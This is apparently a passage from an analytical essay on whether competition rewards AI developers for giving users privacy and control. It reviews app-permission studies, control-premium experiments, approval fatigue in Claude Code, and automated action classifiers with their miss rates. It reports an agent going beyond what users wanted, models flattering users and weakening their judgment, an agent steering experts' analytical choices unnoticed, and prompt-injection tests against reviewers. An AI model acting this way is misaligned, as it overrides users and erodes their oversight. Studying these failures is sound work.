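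When some users place a low value on the service, a monopolist offers everyone the same version, exploits their data moderately and charges a price. With two firms, one exploits little or no data and charges for the service if users value it enough. The other exploits slightly more data than the monopolist did and subsidises its users, for example through discounts. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane compare Microsoft's paid office software, which didn't use customers' information for advertising, with Google's free, advert-funded equivalent.

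Two firms together generally exploit less data than one, but stronger competition between them can undo some of that reduction. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane measure the intensity of competition by how similar users are, since firms with similar customers have to compete for the same people. When users will pay little compared with what their data earns, firms compete mainly by cutting prices or increasing subsidies, and they recover the money by exploiting more data. Users still benefit overall, but from cheaper services rather than more privacy. In these conditions, the more exploitative firm also has more users and higher profits.

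Consumer agents may well start out in those conditions, given how few people in the purchase experiments paid extra for privacy. The model's assumptions also favour competition. It assumes that companies can't change their terms after people have joined, as Facebook did, and that one user's data reveals nothing about anyone else.

### What happened in app stores

*The Privacy Landscape* (Preibusch and Bonneau, 2013), an early comparison of major websites, found considerable differences in data collection among search engines and among social networks. According to Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane, it also found that services with less competition tended to ask for more personal information. Such comparisons can't rule out that the kinds of service with few rivals need more data.

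In *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2020) looked at far more products. They collected details of about 1.5 million apps from Google's Play Store every quarter from October 2015 to January 2018. They used Google's lists of "similar apps" to sort the apps into several thousand smaller markets, because Google's categories can contain more than a hundred thousand apps each. They counted how many of 25 sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, each app requested. The average was 1.33, and about half of the apps requested none.

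Kesler and colleagues found that apps requested more sensitive permissions if they had a large market share or were in a market dominated by a few products. This held when they controlled for what an app did and how it made money, and when they left out permissions that an app plainly needed, such as location for navigation. They found the pattern only among free apps. That fits Srinivasan's argument, since a free app with few rivals can't raise its price and stay free, but it can take more data.

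Causation could still run the other way, with data helping an app win its large share. To test this, Kesler and colleagues used Google's announcement of eight new app categories in July 2016. Moving an app into a new category made its competitors easier for users to find, and developers couldn't predict which apps Google would move. After the move, these apps requested less data. Developers may have reduced their requests for other reasons when their apps moved, but this is better evidence than the comparison between markets.

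Wang studied the reverse case, in which apps suddenly lost rivals. In January 2017 the Chinese government restricted virtual private networks (VPNs), which many people used to reach banned foreign apps. By March 2018 all 49 leading VPN apps that Wang tracked had disappeared from Apple's Chinese app store. Chinese chat and news apps therefore lost foreign competitors. Banking and weather apps did not, because they had faced no major banned rivals.

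Wang compared the two groups using more than 300,000 old versions of Android apps. After the restrictions, apps that had lost rivals requested about 3% more permissions than the comparison group, or 1.3 more per app. In the categories where banned apps had been most popular, the increase was 5.4%. National and international news apps, which had competed with newspapers such as the *New York Times*, increased their requests for sensitive permissions by 7.6%. Regional news apps faced the same government controls but showed no clear increase, so the controls are less likely to have caused the change.

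Competition from rival apps seems to have limited the permission requests users could see, with much less effect on those they couldn't. Android asks users to approve some permissions with a prompt and grants others when they install the app. After the foreign apps left, requests that triggered a prompt barely rose in markets where Chinese apps already differed a good deal on privacy, but rose by about 2% where Chinese apps had been much alike. Requests that triggered no prompt rose by about 3% in both kinds of market.

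These effects are small, and permissions measure what an app can access, not what it does with the data. The foreign apps also tended to request fewer permissions than Chinese ones, so users lost competitors that were more private. Adding a rival funded by advertising might therefore not have the opposite effect.

Other findings are mixed. Wang cites work by Kummer and Schulte showing that larger firms collect less sensitive data than smaller ones. This doesn't directly contradict their study with Kesler, because a large firm can have a small share of a particular market. Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors’ Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, found no apparent change in the sensitive permissions of rival apps after a big technology company bought one of their competitors. On balance, the app evidence supports a modest privacy benefit from competition, and it is strongest for free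 products that had privacy-friendly rivals.

### When does control pay for itself?

Even in a competitive market, a developer has to decide whether a particular protection will earn back its cost. It does so when

qp + sm > c

Here q is the share of existing users who pay extra for the protection, and p is the extra amount they pay. The variable s is the number of users won or kept because of the protection, as a share of existing users, and m is the profit margin on each of them. The protection costs c per existing user, including any advertising revenue the developer gives up.

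Suppose an agent has 1,000 users, and 6% of them would pay an extra $3 a month for a protection that costs $0.50 per user per month to provide. Suppose also that each user won or kept is worth $3.50 a month. These figures are invented, though 6% is in line with the guess that a few per cent of people would pay for privacy every month.

Giving the protection to everyone costs $500 a month. The 60 people who pay extra bring in $180, which leaves $320 to recover. At $3.50 per user, the developer has to win or keep about 92 users, or just over 9% of its user base.

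That target may be too low, because people don't usually pay extra for something that everyone gets free. The 60 might still pay if their plan included a stronger version of the protection. If they didn't pay, the developer would have to win or keep 143 users, or about 14%. If it instead sells the protection only to the 60 who want it, it collects $180, spends $30 and makes $150 a month without having to win any users.

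The result depends heavily on what the protection costs:

| Monthly cost per user | Users to win or keep if 6% still pay $3 | Users to win or keep if nobody pays extra | Monthly profit from selling it only to the 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | None | 3% | $174 |
| $0.50 | 9% | 14% | $150 |
| $2.00 | 52% | 57% | $60 |

A protection that costs the developer little, such as a clear stop button, can easily be worth giving to everyone. One that costs the developer most of its advertising revenue is almost never worth giving to everyone, unless a great many people would otherwise stay away. Selling the protection as an option makes money at every cost in the table, but these calculations leave out the cost of building it, which could make an option with only 60 buyers unprofitable.

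Winning 9% more users may be possible. In the shopping experiment by Erlei and colleagues, bringing back the people deterred by a possible data leak would have increased the number of AI users by at least a third. But these people would have to believe the protection works. DuckDuckGo, which competes on privacy, is a less encouraging comparison, with roughly 2% of US searches.

More competition pushes s and m in opposite directions. When users can switch to a rival, a protection can win or keep more of them, but competition also tends to reduce the profit on each one. If m fell from $3.50 to $1.75, the developer in the example would need to win or keep about 18% of its user base instead of 9%. The added competition would then make a default protection profitable only if it at least doubled the protection's effect on the number of users.

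Competing developers may therefore offer plenty of control and still protect few people. Users who look for the option get it, but most others keep the default. Selling the option also gives the developer a reason not to make the free version too safe, because someone who already feels protected won't pay $3 for more protection.

The option can also disappoint the people who buy it. They may pay to keep their own agent's data out of an advertising business, but many of their emails are also in the inboxes of friends and colleagues who use the free version. The developer also has a reason to be cautious about offering it. Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane point out that wealthier people may be more willing to pay and more valuable to advertisers, so the 60 who sign up could cost the developer more lost advertising revenue per person than the average user would.

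## Does the evidence about privacy carry over to control of agents?

The guess that a few per cent of users would pay every month for protection comes from research on privacy, and it may be wrong for an agent that spends money and deletes files. Privacy research probably understates what a developer can gain by letting users approve or undo an agent's actions. It probably overstates the gain from making sure an agent doesn't favour its maker or an advertiser, because users have almost no way to notice such favouritism.

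### A leaked salary and a wrong ticket

Suppose the traveller's agent mistakenly reveals the traveller's salary to a hotel chain and books Friday's flight from Colorado Springs instead of Denver. The traveller notices the wrong airport when the ticket arrives, knows the agent is to blame and pays $180 to fix it. The leaked salary may add a few dollars to every hotel bill for years without the traveller ever learning why. This kind of uncertainty, which helps explain the privacy paradox, is absent when the agent books the wrong flight.

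Other people's choices also affect a user's control over an agent less than they affect the user's privacy. The traveller's colleagues can reveal the traveller's budget by sharing their own inboxes, but they can't raise the traveller's spending limit. A spending limit costs the developer the purchases that users turn down, but no advertising revenue.

However, data protection may be a weaker selling point for an agent than for a shop. The Berlin students got the same DVD whether or not they disclosed their income. But a traveller who denies the agent access to their inbox gets worse service, because the agent can't find the old booking.

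### What people give up to decide for themselves

Economists have found that many people will accept lower expected earnings to keep control of a decision. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between betting that they would answer a quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Participants separately estimated the chance that each answer would be correct. By their own estimates, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

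Overconfidence doesn't explain the gap. People who overrate themselves also give themselves high estimates, so the 56.4% already includes their overconfidence.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Control Premium* (2012), describes the experiment in more detail. It reports 108 participants, most of them students, and a smaller gap (59.9% against 56.3%). A winning bet paid $20, and the average participant gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 to keep control. People mostly did this when it cost them little. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with a predicted 53.8%. When the estimates were more than twenty points apart, nearly everyone chose the bet that was more likely to win.

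The average also obscures differences between people. As in the privacy experiments, only a minority paid to keep control. Of the 83 people who had the chance, 26 did so at least once.

Another 22 participants in the 2012 version chose between bets after seeing the quiz questions, without estimating any odds. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, compared with 59.9% among people who could see their own estimates. The difference is only borderline significant. If it is real, seeing the estimates weakened the preference for control, whereas shoppers paid more for privacy once they could see ratings. Users might therefore want less control over an agent if its developer showed them how often it succeeds.

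In the quiz experiment, people may simply have preferred relying on their own ability to relying on a stranger's. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested something closer to delegation. Participants acting as bosses could choose a project or leave the choice to a subordinate. They also put a value on equivalent gambles that involved no decision. If the right to decide had no value of its own, the two sets of valuations should have matched. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) reports that people valued keeping the decision 18% to 26% above its practical worth when the boss's and subordinate's interests didn't conflict.

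When their interests did conflict, the premium fell. The opposite seems more likely with AI agents, since a traveller should want more control over an agent that also serves someone else. Korting suggests that fairness explains the drop. A boss who kept control had to impose a worse outcome on another person, and some preferred to avoid that responsibility. Few travellers would feel that way about software, so this result probably doesn't carry over to AI agents.

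Korting's own experiment removed the second person. It mimicked a contract in which an electricity company pays households for the right to switch off their air conditioning when supply is short. Across 32 real programmes of this kind, an average of 9.4% of households took part. Surveys suggest that people both dislike being controlled and distrust energy companies, and low enrolment doesn't show how much each matters.

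In the laboratory, participants earned $1 for each word they found in a puzzle. They had 30 seconds and could pay for 60. Some offers let them buy the extra time cheaply on most occasions but refused it on others. Korting asked what flat fee they would accept in place of such an offer. Someone who cares only about average earnings should name a fee of

F = (1 − p) × c + p × W

Here p is the chance of being refused, c is the cheap price and W is what the extra time is worth to that person. The flat fee leaves them with W − F. The uncertain offer leaves them with W − c when they can buy and nothing when they can't, which averages (1 − p) × (W − c). Setting the two equal gives the formula.

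If the time is worth $3, the cheap price is $0.75 and the chance of refusal is 10%, the fee should be about 98 cents. Korting's participants named fees 9% to 32% higher than predicted, which in this example would be $1.06 to $1.29. On average across the main decisions, 76% of participants showed some premium. These estimates allow for the common tendency to give small probabilities too much weight.

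The premium rose roughly in line with both the stakes and the chance of losing control. If the same holds for agents, users should value approving a flight much more than approving a taxi. Korting also found little sign that losing control widens the gap between buying and selling prices beyond what people already show for ordinary gambles. Winegar and Sunstein, by contrast, found a wide gap for data. The default may therefore affect how much people value control over actions less than it affects how much they value privacy, though it will still decide which controls they end up with.

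All these experiments involved small sums and decisions that took effect within minutes or hours. They show that many people value deciding for themselves, but not that anyone would pay a monthly fee to do so.

### A little control goes a long way

Giving users control could also earn developers money by making people more willing to use an agent at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked in a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by an average of 17.5 places out of 100. The share who chose the model was 32% when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten places, and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

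In a second experiment with 816 people online, Dietvorst and colleagues varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 places | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 places | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 places | 71% | 5.0 |

People wanted some control but cared little about how much. They also earned larger bonuses when they could adjust the model, because more of them used it and it forecast better than they did. In a third experiment, people who could change the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model outperformed them.

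*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) found a similar preference in a cooking game that 116 people played with an AI partner, earning a bonus for each dish. They tried a partner whose behaviour they could adjust, one with fixed settings and one with hidden settings. Most preferred the adjustable partner, and this preference held after accounting for their scores with each partner.

An increase from 47% to about 70% means nearly 50% more users. In the earlier example, a protection costing $0.50 a month needed to win or keep only 9% to 14% more users to break even. If the result carried over, basic control over actions would easily cover its cost.

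But this figure compares a little control with none. Most agents already let users approve or stop something, and once every rival does so, the feature attracts people to agents in general but gives no developer an advantage. To win customers from each other by offering more control, developers would need users to care about the difference between control in two places and control in ten, and the experiment suggests they hardly do.

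The result also suggests that developers could appear to offer control while giving users little of it. A slider that barely changes what the agent does might attract about as many users as real control over it. Limited control wouldn't always harm users. In the forecasting task, tight limits protected people from their own bad adjustments. But if an agent might buy the wrong thing, users could need to overrule it completely.

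### When control is a chore

People who buy an AI agent have already decided to hand over some work, whereas the participants in these experiments were still deciding whether to do so. The people who most want to stay in charge may never buy one. The control premium would then shrink the market without raising the price that the remaining customers will pay.

Wheeler and colleagues asked people who were open to some automation how they wanted the AI to carry out a specific task. In about 66% of the usable answers, people asked it to help, suggest or work alongside them, and in 48% they asked it to do the task itself. Few people asked for the controls that developers might hope to sell. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override the result, and 3.3% asked for sources, reasoning or confirmation that the job was done. The question didn't mention oversight, though, and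 people who ask for suggestions may assume that the final decision is theirs.

In *Choose Your Agent (2026)*, a study of negotiations, some participants preferred an AI adviser, accepting more mental effort in return for feeling in control, while others preferred a delegate to save the effort. Participants were deliberately not told how well the AI performed, so some of those who preferred the adviser may only have been cautious about an unknown system.

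A user can make a privacy decision once, but approving an agent's actions takes attention every time. Suppose a user's time is worth $30 an hour and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds. Reading each prompt then costs about 17 cents. If one minor action in 200 goes wrong, at a cost of $50, and the user catches half of those mistakes, reading a prompt prevents only 12.5 cents of loss on average, so it isn't worth the user's time.

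For the flight, suppose one purchase in 50 goes wrong and costs $250. The same 20 seconds then prevents $2.50 of loss on average. If the agent improves until only one purchase in 2,000 goes wrong, the saving falls to about six cents, and even that prompt is no longer worth the interruption. These figures are invented, but the pattern would hold with others. As agents make fewer mistakes, the practical case for approving their actions weakens, and developers have to rely more on people who like to decide for themselves. The case for protecting data doesn't weaken in the same way, since a more capable agent can infer more from an inbox.

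### Users can like an AI that weakens their judgment

Users also reward some things that work against their control over whose interests an agent serves. In *PRISM-X (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026)*, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models without knowing which was which. Two had extra training on people's ratings of earlier answers. Users scored these two about four and six points higher out of 100 than the original model, and in hypothetical bids offered $0.33 and $0.43 more a week for them.

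The extra training had also made the models act more like friends and flatter users more, by half a point on a ten-point scale, according to an automated grader. Users' ratings were 2.25 points higher for each additional point of flattery, after allowing for the length of the answers and other traits. Multiplying the two figures suggests that flattery accounts for only about one point of the models' advantage in ratings, while more specific, concrete answers account for about two. Flattery therefore helps to sell a model, but on these numbers it helps less than usefulness does.

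In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious loss of judgment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In other cases, people asked Claude to write complete scripts to send to romantic partners or to decide who was right in an argument.

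In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest two explanations. Users may like something in the moment that is bad for them later, or many people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because people usually give them before they know how things turned out.

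Users' later reactions, where Sharma and colleagues could find them, suggest why the type of control matters. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality and acted on them, and most went on believing. One possible reason for the difference is that people reply to a message that goes wrong, while a false belief that the AI keeps confirming may never be challenged.

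If developers train their models on such ratings, competition for approval could reward them for weakening users' judgment. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. This evidence comes from chatbots, mostly from conversations about personal life, and shouldn't be extended to every act of delegation. A traveller who tells the agent to pick any hotel near the meeting has lost nothing that matters to them. Delegation becomes worrying when the agent shapes the traveller's idea of a good hotel and the traveller likes the agent more for it.

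### What users can see and what they can't

A traveller can test an agent's spending limit in a minute by setting it at $200 and asking for a $250 flight, but has no equally simple way to check whether the agent favours hotels that pay its developer.

Stocker and Lehr describe several points at which the "shadow principals" behind an agent can influence it. A model provider can shape its goals in training, and others can manipulate the information it receives while it works. Advertisers may have a growing reason to influence agents, because websites sell human attention and an agent that shops for someone doesn't look at adverts. Stocker and Lehr therefore expect advertisers to move some of their budgets to AI developers. Users could keep approving actions while wrongly believing that they alone control the agent. Stocker and Lehr don't measure how often this happens, and the incentives they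 describe are only starting to take effect.

Travellers would have difficulty detecting this kind of influence from their own experience. Suppose the agent's choices cost a traveller an extra $12 a night, and hotel prices typically differ from what the traveller expects by about $40 for ordinary reasons. After ten one-night trips, chance alone could easily produce an average difference of $12. The traveller would need about 43 trips to be reasonably sure that something was wrong, and would have to know what a loyal agent would have paid each time. A researcher who ran a thousand test bookings could find the same bias quickly.

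Visible controls may even keep users from noticing that less visible ones are missing. An approval prompt shows the $240 room that the agent picked but not the better $190 room it passed over. The traveller approves the $240 room and feels in charge. People in the forecasting experiments thought better of the model when they could adjust its forecasts, so a disloyal agent with good approval prompts might well earn more trust than a loyal one without them.

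Some of the privacy experiments gave shoppers privacy ratings or labels. Nobody offers travellers anything comparable for an agent's loyalty to its user, so the experiments overstate how much the market would reward that loyalty.

### How the four parts compare

Control over data is the closest match to the privacy evidence, but to keep it, an agent's user has to give up some performance as well as money. How the agent gets the data also matters. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues rated the acceptability of personalisation at an average of 74 out of 100 when they supplied their preferences themselves, and 53 when the AI inferred them from things such as chat history or demographics. They still found inferred preferences useful, which suggests that some would let a good enough agent infer theirs.

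The evidence is hardest to apply to control over leaving. Korting's participants paid extra to keep an option open, so people might value the freedom to take an agent's memory elsewhere. But the participants expected to use their option almost immediately. A new customer has no stored memories to move, no plans to leave, and no way to check how well an export works until there is something to export. A developer that makes leaving easy also loses some customers it would otherwise have kept.

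| Part of control | When users notice a failure | Privacy evidence and the likely reward | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Rarely | Slightly overstates it | Withholding data also makes the agent less useful |
| Actions | Often the same day | Understates it for basic controls, less clearly for further ones | People give up money to decide for themselves, and a little control attracts many users |
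| Whose interests the agent serves | Almost never | Overstates it | Shoppers could compare sellers' privacy, but users can't compare agents' loyalty |
| Leaving | When they try to leave | Probably overstates it | The benefit comes late and only to those who go |

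## What do users do with the controls they already have?

Programmers have used AI agents for longer and more heavily than most people, so their habits are the best record of how people use approval prompts and stop buttons after the first few weeks. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Many of them turn approval prompts off as they gain experience, and those who leave them on nearly always click yes. Users make more use of two other controls, interrupting the agent while it works and sending back plans they don't like.

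### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, experienced users let the agent run without manual approval about twice as often as new users and interrupted it nearly twice as often. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching the whole job. Another reading is that people get tired of supervising and give up control.

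Some of the study's other figures do suggest that people are giving up control. On the platform Anthropic runs for outside developers, 87% of agents' actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones, where a mistake is harder to spot. Claude Code usually works for less than a minute before it stops, but the longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people probably watch it work for that long.

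Users' reasons for interrupting give some support to Anthropic's view. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent in 32% of cases, and changed what they wanted in another 5%. But in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step alone.

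Some of the rise in interruptions may come from users turning off approval prompts, since they can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and many people who disliked the agent must have stopped using it before their 750th session. The averages don't show whether the users who turned off prompts were also the ones interrupting.

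Both readings are probably true, but of different people. Programmers can supervise an agent loosely because they can run the finished code and see whether it works. The traveller from Denver can't test a hotel booking that way.

### Do people read the prompts?

Users who leave permission prompts on show signs of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

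Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people would notice a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, a prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

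Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through, they would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

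Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains the decline, but it can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands when they had seen few prompts. They may have been less careful because they were working on somebody else's code and had nothing of their own to lose, and some may not have understood the commands. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

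Individual approvals can work better when there are fewer of them and people understand what they are approving. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action stopped more overreach than people who had written rules in advance. The approvals concerned spending, email and private information, which are easier to judge than a line of code.

### Claude Code stops asking

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing default "purposefully conservative" because the agent had to ask before every file change and shell command. It introduced auto mode, in which the classifier gives those approvals, as an optional preview. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Enterprise customers kept the old default at first so their administrators could review the change. In late October Anthropic began extending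 automated review to most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the default in Claude Code on every plan, except for organisations using a special configuration for US health-privacy law.

In auto mode, Claude can usually read files and edit the project it is working on without review. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as deleting data or sending it elsewhere. If it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can also switch back to manual approval with a keystroke. Those who had already chosen another default mode kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to change.

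Customers have a strong reason to accept the new default. Anthropic found that, within teams and enterprises that adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). If auto mode caused the whole difference, a team that kept manual approval would submit a fifth fewer pull requests than it could have. By comparison, most shoppers in the privacy experiments wouldn't pay even a few per cent more for protection. But keen programmers may have adopted auto mode first, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

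Anthropic supplied nearly all of this evidence, and it benefits when its agent runs for longer, because longer runs make its most capable models more useful and some business customers pay by usage. The company did give something up when it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's work. Its figures on real harm are weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison would mislead if the system flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode.

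An earlier post by Anthropic's engineers, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases, or about nine, in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The post says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August Anthropic compared the classifier with an average user clicking through prompts, who is much easier to beat than a careful one. That is the right comparison for choosing a default, because a default mostly affects average users, but it gives careful users no reason to switch.

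The evidence for the October extension is weaker. Anthropic's published results cover only Claude Code, and people using the other apps for mail or documents may read their prompts more carefully than paid testers read shell commands.

### Preventing damage and following wishes

A classifier that stops an agent from deleting a database may still let it do something the user didn't want. Suppose a traveller prefers to fly in the night before a meeting, and the agent books a dawn flight instead. The booking doesn't destroy or leak anything, so a check for damage wouldn't stop it.

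Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and is meant to block actions that go beyond the request. In most of the misses Anthropic's engineers examined, it correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no rewording worth its drawbacks.

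According to its documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request or instructions call for them. In the February study, Claude Code had stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and Anthropic described such stops as an important kind of oversight. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and sought approval for an action in 11%. Skipping the first two kinds of question saves the user time but leaves more of the user's choices to the agent.

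Users can still set limits in conversation. If someone types "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployment until the user lifts the restriction. But the software shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message containing the restriction. Anthropic therefore recommends writing a rule in the settings for any limit that must be guaranteed. Users who know this have more control than those who reasonably assume that telling the agent is enough.

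The software developer Simon Willison objected in March that checks by an AI model are inherently unpredictable. He would rather have agents run by default in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with fixed limits on which files and websites they can reach. A sandbox gives the user a firmer guarantee against damage, but neither method can tell whether an agent has booked a dawn flight when the user wanted an evening one.

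### What rival coding agents do by default

Cursor's *Run Modes* records that the code editor made a similar system, Auto-review, the "recommended default" for its built-in agent on 29 May 2026, eleven weeks before Anthropic's change to Claude Code. A week earlier, Cursor had withdrawn the "Ask Every Time" setting for new users. They can get the same behaviour by choosing a list of pre-approved actions and leaving it empty, which few people would think to try. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on separate machines, never ask for approval.

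Cursor also steered existing users towards the new mode. In June, Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* that the prompt for approving a single command had a new box, already ticked. Anyone who clicked "Run" without unticking it switched their general setting to Auto-review. Cursor's representative called the box "an intentional nudge" and accepted that it wasn't clear enough on consent. A later support thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, describes the box as still ticked by default. Given how automatically people approve prompts, the number who end up in Auto-review is poor evidence of how many wanted it.

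OpenAI has been more cautious with Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends requests to leave the sandbox to a second AI agent instead of the user. In its illustration of the system's use inside OpenAI, 720 of every 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing agent allowed 713 of them, and Codex found another way to proceed after four of the seven refusals, so only three reached the user. However, OpenAI launched this system as an option, and *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that requests go to the user by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex starts with network access turned off and, on a user's own computer, runs in a sandbox. These defaults are closer to what Willison asked for.

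All three companies are moving towards fewer interruptions, and they advertise it. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* promises longer work with "fewer approval prompts and safer execution". Competition is a likely reason, since programmers can easily notice which agent keeps stopping. But the companies would face the problem of overly broad permission rules even without rivals. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's own staff wrote rules allowing any command beginning with the word "python", much as Claude Code's users do. Better models also make automated review more practical for everyone at once, so we can't tell from the timing which of these causes is responsible.

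Competition may improve automated reviewers as well as remove permission prompts. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test whether malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads could make it harm its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against a version of Codex using its own automated reviewer. But fewer than 0.1% succeeded against the Claude models even with auto mode off, so the models themselves account for almost all of the difference. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the result. Still, Anthropic's decision to publish the comparison suggests that it expects customers to care about it.

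Developers haven't removed every kind of control. In October Cursor added a setting, off by default, that makes the agent ask before reading files outside the current project.

### Many small approvals or a few decisions that matter

Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual actions, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Changing a plan takes little effort, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. The rejections show that many people read plans and act on them, though some probably just wanted something added and hadn't caught a mistake.

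Small approvals also use up the attention that larger ones need. In the earlier example, one flight purchase in 50 went wrong and cost the traveller $250, an average loss of $5 per purchase. A traveller as alert as the testers were early in a session would catch 17% of mistakes, so an approval prompt would save 85 cents on average. After 50 trivial prompts, the same traveller would catch 5%, and the prompt would save 25 cents. Travellers would surely recognise a wrong airport more often than testers recognised a bad command, but trivial prompts could affect them in a similar way. So an agent that asks less often may give its user more control over important purchases.

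In February Anthropic also advised lawmakers against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes. The advice suits a company that sells agents, but the later experiment with testers supports it. If a law required hundreds of approvals, people would mostly click "approve" without reviewing the actions.

Even when users keep the important decisions for themselves, the agent can still influence what they choose. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts in causal inference, the study of what causes what, analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. On the analytical decisions, the experts chose the favoured option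 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and some of the experts may not have minded which one they used. But few seemed aware of the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

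The agent's attempt to influence the recommendation directly had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Its earlier influence may have mattered more. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from only the options the agent happened to favour, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. A traveller who reads the final itinerary carefully may likewise be approving choices the agent made much earlier, such as which airports to search and which hotels to leave out.

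## What are developers of consumer agents competing on?

Programmers soon notice how often a coding agent interrupts them, but people who use an agent for shopping and email see much less of its work. Millions of them have tried Muse, a personal agent that Meta released to US adults on 8 September 2026. Meta markets Muse mainly on privacy, but its early growth probably owes more to free help with errands and heavy advertising.

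### What Meta promises

According to Meta (2026), each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud that holds the agent and the user's data. A second agent on the same machine, called Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks the user before it buys something or sends an email, and it shows a record of what it has done and what it plans to do. Users decide which apps to connect and what Muse can do in them. For example, they can let it read their mail but not send any.

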